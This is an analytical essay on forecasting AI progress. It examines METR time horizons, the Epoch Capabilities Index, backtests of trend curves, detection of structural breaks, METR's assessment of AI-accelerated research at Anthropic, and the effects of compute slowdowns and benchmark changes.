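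METR's January 2026 task set contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

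For each model, METR fits a success curve. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the METR time horizon is the *t* at which log₂ *t* = α/β.

The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. On a nine-hour task, about four times its METR time horizon, GPT-5 would succeed about 24% of the time.

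METR uses the models' release dates only to fit its trend line, not to fit the success curves. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method.

### How the index joins benchmarks

The ECI uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

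score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Each benchmark has its own slope *a*. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty *D*. On an invented benchmark with *a* = 3 and *D* = 2, GPT-5 (capability 2.65) would score about 88% and GPT-4 (capability 1.60) about 23%.

The original data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method still works because a model with scores on both an easy and a hard benchmark links the two, so an old model and a new one can share a scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Since only differences matter, the researchers fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to zero.

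The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero on it, and the researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty in such cases. A single index value also doesn't show how a model is specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index value implied, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. If developers put more effort into one kind of skill, the index could rise faster or more slowly depending on which benchmarks it contains.

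### Error bars a year wide

METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower, a gap of about 3.5 doublings, or about a year of progress at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. In a note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

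The interval comes from resampling the tasks and repeating the fit, so it widens when only a few tasks are hard enough to challenge the newest models. When METR added tasks in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, nearly saturated the larger set too. Its interval therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, slightly wider than Opus 4.5's original interval.

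Resampling also doesn't account for errors in the task lengths. METR rated 31 tasks in the January set at eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only 5 of them. A statistician who works with METR, replying to a critique, recalled hearing that only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured time, among some tasks that had both.

These errors matter less for comparisons between models, because the same unusually easy or mislabelled tasks affect all of them. They also matter less for the growth rate, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so a twofold error at one end changes the slope only slightly. But according to METR's note, METR researcher Tom Cunningham worries that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

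METR's time horizons, and forecasts of them, apply only to the kind of work that METR tests, not to office work in general. According to METR, time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### The March 2025 trend line after 20 months

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the leading time horizon was about an hour. The table extends the trend from there at two rates that Kwa and colleagues estimated, a long-run doubling time of seven months and a faster one of about four months for 2024.

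| Date | Leading estimate | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| November 2025 | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.2 hours | 4 hours |
| February 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 7 hours | 32 hours |

After 20 months, the long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7. The trend predicted a time horizon of 27 hours in December 2027, 13 months too late. Measured in doublings, its error was still about 60% smaller than that of a forecast of no change, while the error of the four-month rate was about 95% smaller.

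The long-run trend's forecast was within a factor of 3 of the measured value in November 2025 but not in February 2026. At that tolerance, its forecast horizon is therefore between 8 and 11 months, close to the nine months given by the random-walk formula. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single starting date, and the February forecast would still have been within a factor of 3 if the value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval.

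It isn't clear that forecasters should have used the four-month rate in March 2025, when it rested on little more than a year of data. In August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Extending the 135-day rate from GPT-5 would have predicted a time horizon of 26 hours in November 2026, which was almost exactly right, while the 210-day rate would have predicted about 11 hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

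More aggressive curves overestimated progress over the same period. A commenter on tdo's post read the faster-than-exponential curve in the "AI 2027" scenario as implying that AI would complete 4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025. A METR researcher later put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success at about 42 minutes.

The November 2026 value also comes from a different test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as including some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. In one of METR's tests of judgement, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

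The estimated time horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, or one doubling every 7.7 months. That is more than twice the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report. Either the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, or the new tasks give lower values than the old ones would have. The 27-hour estimate is therefore only a rough check on the 2025 extrapolation.

### A good forecast and its revision

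In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Extrapolating from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at the historical doubling time gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because the recent trend might have been faster.

Then METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. To grow from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, it would have to double every 3.3 months. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and the same growth from 5.3 hours would reach only 44 hours.

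The original forecast was off by about 12% from METR's November figure, and the revision was off by a factor of nearly four. The revision could still turn out to be right about the old kind of task, because the year isn't over and the November tasks aren't the ones Cotra had in mind. Cotra had other evidence for the revision. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks at least some of the time, all of them rated at more than eight hours, and AI agents had written a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months.

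Even so, the episode shows that one noisy estimate can move a forecast by more than a year's worth of ordinary error. A forecaster can reduce this effect by starting from the fitted line, or from a point between the line and the newest value. Wider error bars on the new value justify a smaller move towards it, and for Opus 4.6 the upper end of the error bars was 12 times the lower end.

### Eight curves and four measures

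Epoch AI did the most systematic backtest of these indicators in April 2026, when it examined whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the METR time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend at a date chosen by a statistical rule. Five were smooth curves that speed up over time, ranging from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The last was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

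The test used an expanding window that first ended in January 2024 for the METR time horizon and between June 2024 and January 2025 for the other measures. Epoch AI recorded the typical error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use the six-month error as the main comparison. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and the main conclusions did not change.

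The two-line model gave the best forecasts of the ECI, the METR time horizon and the mathematics index. Its line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as its line for other models. A single straight line gave the best forecasts of WeirdML V2 scores. On that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

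For each of the three measures that accelerated, several other curves did nearly as well as the two-line model. Epoch AI considered another curve equally good if it came out ahead in at least 5% of trials that left out a single data point or a tenth of the daily data. Because of these near-ties, Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate.

The windows also make it hard to find a forecast horizon from this test. The 12-month window includes every model released in those 12 months, even in the first week. If errors grow with lead time, the error for the whole window is smaller than the error a full year ahead.

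### Could a forecaster have chosen the winner?

Epoch AI fitted each curve using only earlier data, but it chose the curves in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had changed the trend. The two-line model was a straight line until the first reasoning model came out in September 2024.

A forecaster could have thought of the split soon afterwards, but would have had almost no data for it. The first two reasoning models to hold the ECI record were o1-mini and o1, and the score rose by 6 points between them in at most 104 days. A line through those two scores rises by at least 21 points a year, which is 50% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI now reports.

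The forecaster would also have had to guess that all the later record-holders would be reasoning models. This was less obvious in late 2024 than it is now, because it depended on the strategy of several companies. The category "reasoning model" also partly reflects hindsight. Epoch AI says that companies started using more computation to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training at about the same time, so a forecaster then might have grouped the models differently.

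The line with an automatic bend is a fairer candidate because a forecaster could have specified it years earlier without knowing about reasoning models, but it didn't perform best. The two-line model therefore describes what happened between 2024 and early 2026 well, but its backtest probably understates the errors a real forecaster would have made.

Only results since April 2026 can test it properly. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the ECI's growth of 14 points a year show no return to the earlier pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January revision, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that is right, extending the recent fast trend for three years would fail because the growth rate changed, as it did for forecasts that extended the earlier, slower trend.

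### Four curves with the same past

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares curves by how well they explain the individual task results, whereas Epoch AI's test compared them by their forecasts. It uses a Bayesian method to jointly estimate the difficulty of every task, the ability of every model and the path of ability over time. The method starts from stated assumptions and returns a probability distribution for each unknown.

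The analysis tries a straight line (exponential growth in the METR time horizon), a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predict left-out task results about equally well, but their forecasts are very different. The table shows when they predict AI would have a 50% chance of completing one-month and 125-year tasks.

| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
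|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | – | almost never | – |

The dates predicted by the straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months for one-month tasks and by two and a half years for 125-year tasks. Each curve's interval assumes that the curve is correct, so none of the intervals covers the possibility that the S-curve is correct. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

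The "month" here appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours. At the straight line's doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to METR's working month of 167 hours by the autumn of 2027, about a year before the date in the table. The two definitions of a month differ by about two doublings, so it helps to check the number of hours before comparing forecasts for "one-month tasks".

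The analysis also included a curve with a finite-time singularity. The data barely changed the singularity's estimated date from the one set by the starting assumptions, so METR's results are not evidence for or against a singularity.

A METR researcher replied that the main analysis used only the newer data. METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the researcher expected only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period well. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves scored within about three points of one another on the measure of fit, compared with six points on the newer data, so the older data didn't show which curve was best. None of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet well.

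The replies weakened the post's other claim more, that METR's 80% figures are ten times too high. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the very hard ones lower a model's average success rate. After allowing for this, the analyst got 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% success, while METR had reported about 15. METR's researcher answered that METR's curves already include this variation, because they average over all tasks of a given length. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got values about twice as high as METR's for recent leading models. The analyst's estimates were probably lower because they included the tasks with guessed human times, which makes difficulty look more variable than it is. The analyst admitted misdescribing METR's method.

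Competent statisticians working from much the same results thus disagree widely about the 80% level but hardly at all about the trend. The analyst notes that the choice between the two definitions of 80% success moves the forecast dates less than its effect on the level might suggest. For one-month tasks on the straight line, it moves the date from February 2029 to October 2030.

### Doubling times, levels and equal steps

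Two reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 reached a similar conclusion using other methods. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler also tried counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, because a person giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Including these attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by 14%.

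Errors of this size have little effect on dates when growth is fast. A 47% increase shifts dates by two months at the current doubling time. Even the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in human times shifts them by only about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time accumulates, and after three years it amounts to about one doubling, nearly as much as the factor of 2.3.

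ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because METR has not published the necessary data. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, which would distort the doubling time itself.

Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their flexible curve also predicted results held back from the fit better than the usual method did.

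Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 could therefore be an illusion caused by models crossing an easy stretch of the scale. But the leading models were past 30 minutes by March 2025, and the METR time horizon then grew from about one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, doubling roughly every four months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their result mainly matters for longer tasks, where another flat or steep stretch could change the apparent growth rate even if the pace of AI research stayed the same.

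The level matters most to someone who wants to know what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

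Part of this gap comes from the conversion. Naam's inferred value for the leading model in September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80% success, but METR's highest estimate two months later was 27 hours at 50%. GPT-5's 80% figure was less than a fifth of its 50% figure. If that ratio still holds, METR's 80% figure would be about five hours. The gap would then shrink by roughly a factor of five, but Naam's figures for actual use would still be around 25 times shorter. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and everyday work often has neither, so a large gap is plausible even if the trend in METR's chart is correct.

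### Tasks that take months or years

Forecasts three years ahead reach task lengths that METR cannot yet measure and may not be able to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. In a note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job that involves normal feedback from a manager, or only one that involves none. METR could not answer this with its method because it had no tasks that involved working back and forth with a person.

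Cotra suspects that the idea of a time horizon may stop making sense at a few weeks of work. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging task among several people, but a project that takes years can nearly always be divided into smaller pieces. If the division were perfect, AI agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and the METR time horizon would jump from weeks to close to infinity. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task.

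According to METR's note, growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on task length, but forecasts are very sensitive to this assumption. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating the parameter.

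### The index three years ahead

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains the clearest long-range forecast of a capability index. The record score on the index had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that trend for three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which the paper converts into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks.

The conversion uses a line fitted to models that have both an index value and a METR estimate:

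METR time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

With a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. The published figure of 17 weeks is closer to the second, so it seems to use 168-hour weeks. That makes the forecast about 2,900 hours, or 17 of METR's working months. Reading the published figure as 40-hour weeks would understate the forecast by a factor of four.

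The forecast has held up well so far. Judging by the two models that anchor the published ECI, one unit in the paper equals 24 to 29 points, so 0.55 units a year is 13 to 16 points. At that rate, the record would rise from GPT-5's 150 to between 161 and 164 in ten months. The actual record in June 2026 was 162.5. The match is approximate because Epoch AI has changed the benchmarks and the statistical method since the paper. METR's time horizon, growing from 27 hours at METR's latest rate, would reach about 2,300 hours in October 2028, close to the forecast.

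The narrow interval for 2028 is less reliable. Its upper end is 11.5 times its lower end, and uncertainty in the past growth rate alone would produce a factor of 11.4 over three years, so the interval leaves almost no room for other sources of error.

The researchers tested how a change in that rate would have affected a forecast made from data up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible one for a forecast. The forecast only slightly underestimated progress over the following year, which is reassuring about forecasts one year ahead.

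A more pessimistic calculation uses the growth rates they found before and after a break in April 2024, 0.35 and 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who kept using the earlier rate after the break would have underestimated the METR time horizon by a further factor of about 3.5 each year. With a tolerance of a factor of 3, the forecast horizon is about 10 or 11 months, about the same as for METR's own seven-month trend. The two results are not independent, because the same models caused both misses.

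Noticing the break quickly would help. The researchers used simulated data to test how soon their index could detect a doubling in the rate of progress, and with realistic noise it took two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. A forecaster who changed the trend line after every detection would often abandon one that was still correct.

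## Changes of trend and changes of measuring instrument

When new values are well above a trend line, a forecaster has to decide whether AI progress has sped up and whether the faster pace will last. METR also changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons twice in 2026, so some of the rise in measured time horizons may come from those changes rather than from the models.

### Breaks, jumps and luck

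A structural break is a lasting change in the rate or form of a trend. A single high value can have other causes. If the value was high by chance, the next values fall back to the old line. If one unusually good model raised the series, later values stay above the old line but run parallel to it. The pace may also be rising gradually, with no particular date of change.

The table shows how many doublings an indicator with a seven-month doubling time would rise above its old trend line in three such cases.

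| Change | After 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden break to a four-month doubling time | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Gradual change to the same rate over two years | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| One-off gain of one doubling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After a year, the break and the one-off gain differ by only 0.3 doublings, well within the usual measurement error. They become easy to tell apart only in the second year.

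Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview left forecasters in 2026 with the problem of telling a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than the trend would imply. If so, later models would return to a slower pace, though perhaps still faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

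A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does, so a forecaster who sees only the total might look for a change of trend that never happened. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

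### How long a break goes unnoticed

Suppose an indicator's doubling time falls suddenly from seven months to four. The gap between the new values and the old line then opens at

1/4 − 1/7 = 0.107 doublings a month.

If single measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, a gap of two standard deviations is 1.4 doublings, which takes about 13 months to open at 0.107 doublings per month. By then the indicator is 2.6 times as high as the old trend predicts. The error reaches a factor of 3 less than two months later, so a user who can tolerate errors up to that size would get almost no warning.

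The 13 months is only an average, since half of the measurements taken then would still fall short of the two-standard-deviation mark. Checking every month also creates false alarms. Even if the trend had not changed, at least one of 13 monthly values would have a 26% chance of rising above the mark by luck. Requiring three standard deviations cuts the risk to about 3% but lengthens the delay to nearly 20 months.

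Using all the measurements since the break is faster than waiting for one extreme value. If the forecaster knows the old line and the date of the break, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is

0.7 / √(Σ*t*²),

where *t* is the number of months between the break and each measurement. Later measurements count for more because the gap is wider by then. The change of 0.107 reaches two standard errors once the squares add up to 171. With one measurement a month this takes 8 months, with two a month it takes six and a half, and with one every two months it takes 10.

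Most of this gain depends on knowing when the break happened. A forecaster who fits a new line to the recent values, without assuming where it starts, needs 13 monthly measurements to detect the same change, which is hardly faster than waiting for a single outlier. Halving the scatter would help more, because it would halve the 13-month wait for an outlier.

All these delays hold only if departures from the trend are temporary. If they last, as in a random walk, they accumulate and can look like a change in slope. With the yearly volatility of 0.82 found earlier for the METR time horizon, the same break would take about 3.4 years to stand out by two standard deviations, and measuring more often would not shorten this delay. Some of that volatility is measurement error, so the realistic delay is probably between one and three years.

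Measuring the causes of a break in trend could give earlier warning than capability scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research is done by AI and how they allocate their compute. Either could change months before capability scores move enough to show a break.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

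AI that does AI research is the most likely cause of a lasting acceleration, because each better model could speed up work on the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

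Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

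That range makes a large difference to a long forecast. The ECI's trend is 14 points a year. If the whole frontier sped up from that rate by a factor of 1.3 to 3, it would gain between 55 and 126 points in three years.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the aim was to avoid helping other developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Readers can therefore partly check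 the index estimate, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI to explain the doubling. Better software and more training compute both contribute to capability. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling software progress with no extra compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's final guess is a speedup of about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold, which fits, although people don't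 judge their own productivity very reliably.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share credited to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers work faster also has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

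With compute fixed, tripling the rate of software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute grows in proportion to labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the growth in compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

The disagreement matters for forecasts because an acceleration that depends on growing experiment budgets will fade when that growth slows. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads METR's result as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute prevents extra labour from speeding up research much. The result does not rule out a shortage that starts to matter later. Davidson therefore now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

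METR's assessment also illustrates the detection delay. Although METR had access to data on unreleased models, the assessment came out 13 months after October 2025, the start of the faster pace in METR's measurements. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra reports that Anthropic had just said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks the company already had. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show who is right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

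### A model in which compute sets the pace

The best-developed argument for a slowdown comes from November 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that the METR time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by *A*, a measure of how efficiently algorithms use it. Improvements in *A* come from experiments that use an amount of compute *E*:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

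Here λ measures how much experiments help, and a positive β means that further improvements get harder to find. *A* can grow at a steady percentage rate only if the extra experiments exactly offset this difficulty, which makes its growth rate λ/β times that of *E*. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, and the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power γ, then

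growth of the METR time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from other research. The METR time horizon should therefore grow nearly as fast as compute, and OpenAI's figures for 2018 to 2025 roughly match this.

The researchers checked whether γ stays constant by comparing small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. However, the curve flattened somewhat among the largest models, and they did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

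Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the formula predicts a METR time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The stricter milestone is delayed more because models reach it later, so more of the growth towards it happens after the slowdown begins.

### The two arguments against the 2026 record

The compute model is based on the observation that the METR time horizon had grown at a constant rate since 2019, but that growth has since sped up. If growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, and compute had been growing fivefold a year, then compute would now have to grow about 23-fold a year to match the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Known training runs and chip sales have grown far more slowly. Larger experiment budgets of the kind Tadepalli describes could explain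 part of the gap, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

The model also treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out the effect that METR reports. Its appendix adds human researchers, whose numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Cotra's tenfold labour gain has a much larger effect in the same formula. If the gain came over one year, with compute growing fivefold, the METR time horizon would grow about 1.6 times as fast as without it. With compute growth halved, the time horizon would still grow about 17% faster than with full compute growth and no labour gain. These figures are rough, since the formula describes steady growth and labour is unlikely to increase tenfold every year.

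The projected dates look too late as well. If the METR time horizon now doubled every 14 months, half its old rate, it would still go from 27 hours to a month of work by about the end of 2029. At 80% reliability, the horizon may be about five hours, judging by GPT-5's ratio. It would then reach a month of work in late 2032 at the slow rate or in mid-2028 at the most recent rate. The slowdown in compute growth was not due yet, so its effect is untested. There are still good reasons to expect that slowdown, but the claim that compute alone sets the pace has failed.

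Public scores give the acceleration argument only weak support. The record on the public ECI rose 13.4 points in the 11 months to August 2025 and 12.5 points in the next 10 months, or about 15 points a year in both periods. If AI research had sped up by a factor of two across the industry, the rate in the second period should have been much higher. Unreleased models may explain why it wasn't, and so may a speed-up limited to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, adding newer internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. Forecasters who use only public data may therefore notice a break in the trend later than people inside the companies.

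### When the test changes

A new version of a test can bend a trend even if AI progress has not changed. To join two versions, a researcher gives the same models both tests and fits

new score = α + β × old score,

usually on a logarithmic or logit scale. If the slope β is 1, the versions differ by a simple shift. The forecaster can then move the old values up or down by α, and the growth rate stays the same. Any other slope changes the growth rate.

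Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared results for seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and its January 2026 set. The slope of the new results against the old was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. One doubling on the old tasks therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, so a seven-month doubling time on the old scale becomes 5.8 months on the new scale even if AI itself has not changed.

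That would account for a little over a quarter of the apparent speed-up from 7 months to 3.6, and the top of the interval would account for half. The true share could be larger, because Costa's method treats the old measurements as exact, and errors in those measurements tend to lower the estimated slope. The slope also depends on which models are included, and would be nearly 1.5 using only GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4. But the new tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI also found acceleration on measures that METR's tasks do not affect.

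Seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa calculates that the smallest difference in slope the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting was about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. Over three years at a seven-month doubling time, a 10% error in slope adds up to about half a doubling.

For bounded scores, whether progress appears to change speed can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in percentage points. A forecaster who joined the two tests using raw percentages would therefore find that progress sped up by almost a third at the switch, while one who used logits would find almost no change. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

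Organisations usually replace a test when the best models are close to solving it. New tests therefore tend to appear just after rapid progress, which makes it hard to separate the effect of switching tests from a real change in the trend. The best protection is to keep running a group of old and new models, from weak to strong, on both the old test and the new one.

### Missing compute figures and a single source

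Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems, with evidence up to August 12, 2026. Only seven have both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models have compute estimates but no METR measurement. METR measured 26 of the 27 closed models, but 19 of those 27 lack a compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

None of the seven systems can therefore date from 2026. A forecast that converts each model's compute into a METR time horizon has to use a relationship measured before the latest speed-up. Filling the gaps with averages would probably make the problem worse, because the missing values are for the newest closed models, which are likely to use compute differently from older ones. The compute-slowdown model avoided needing these values by using OpenAI's total spending, but that total does not show how much compute went into any particular model. Costa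 chose the 62 systems partly for this analysis, so the proportions do not apply to AI models in general.

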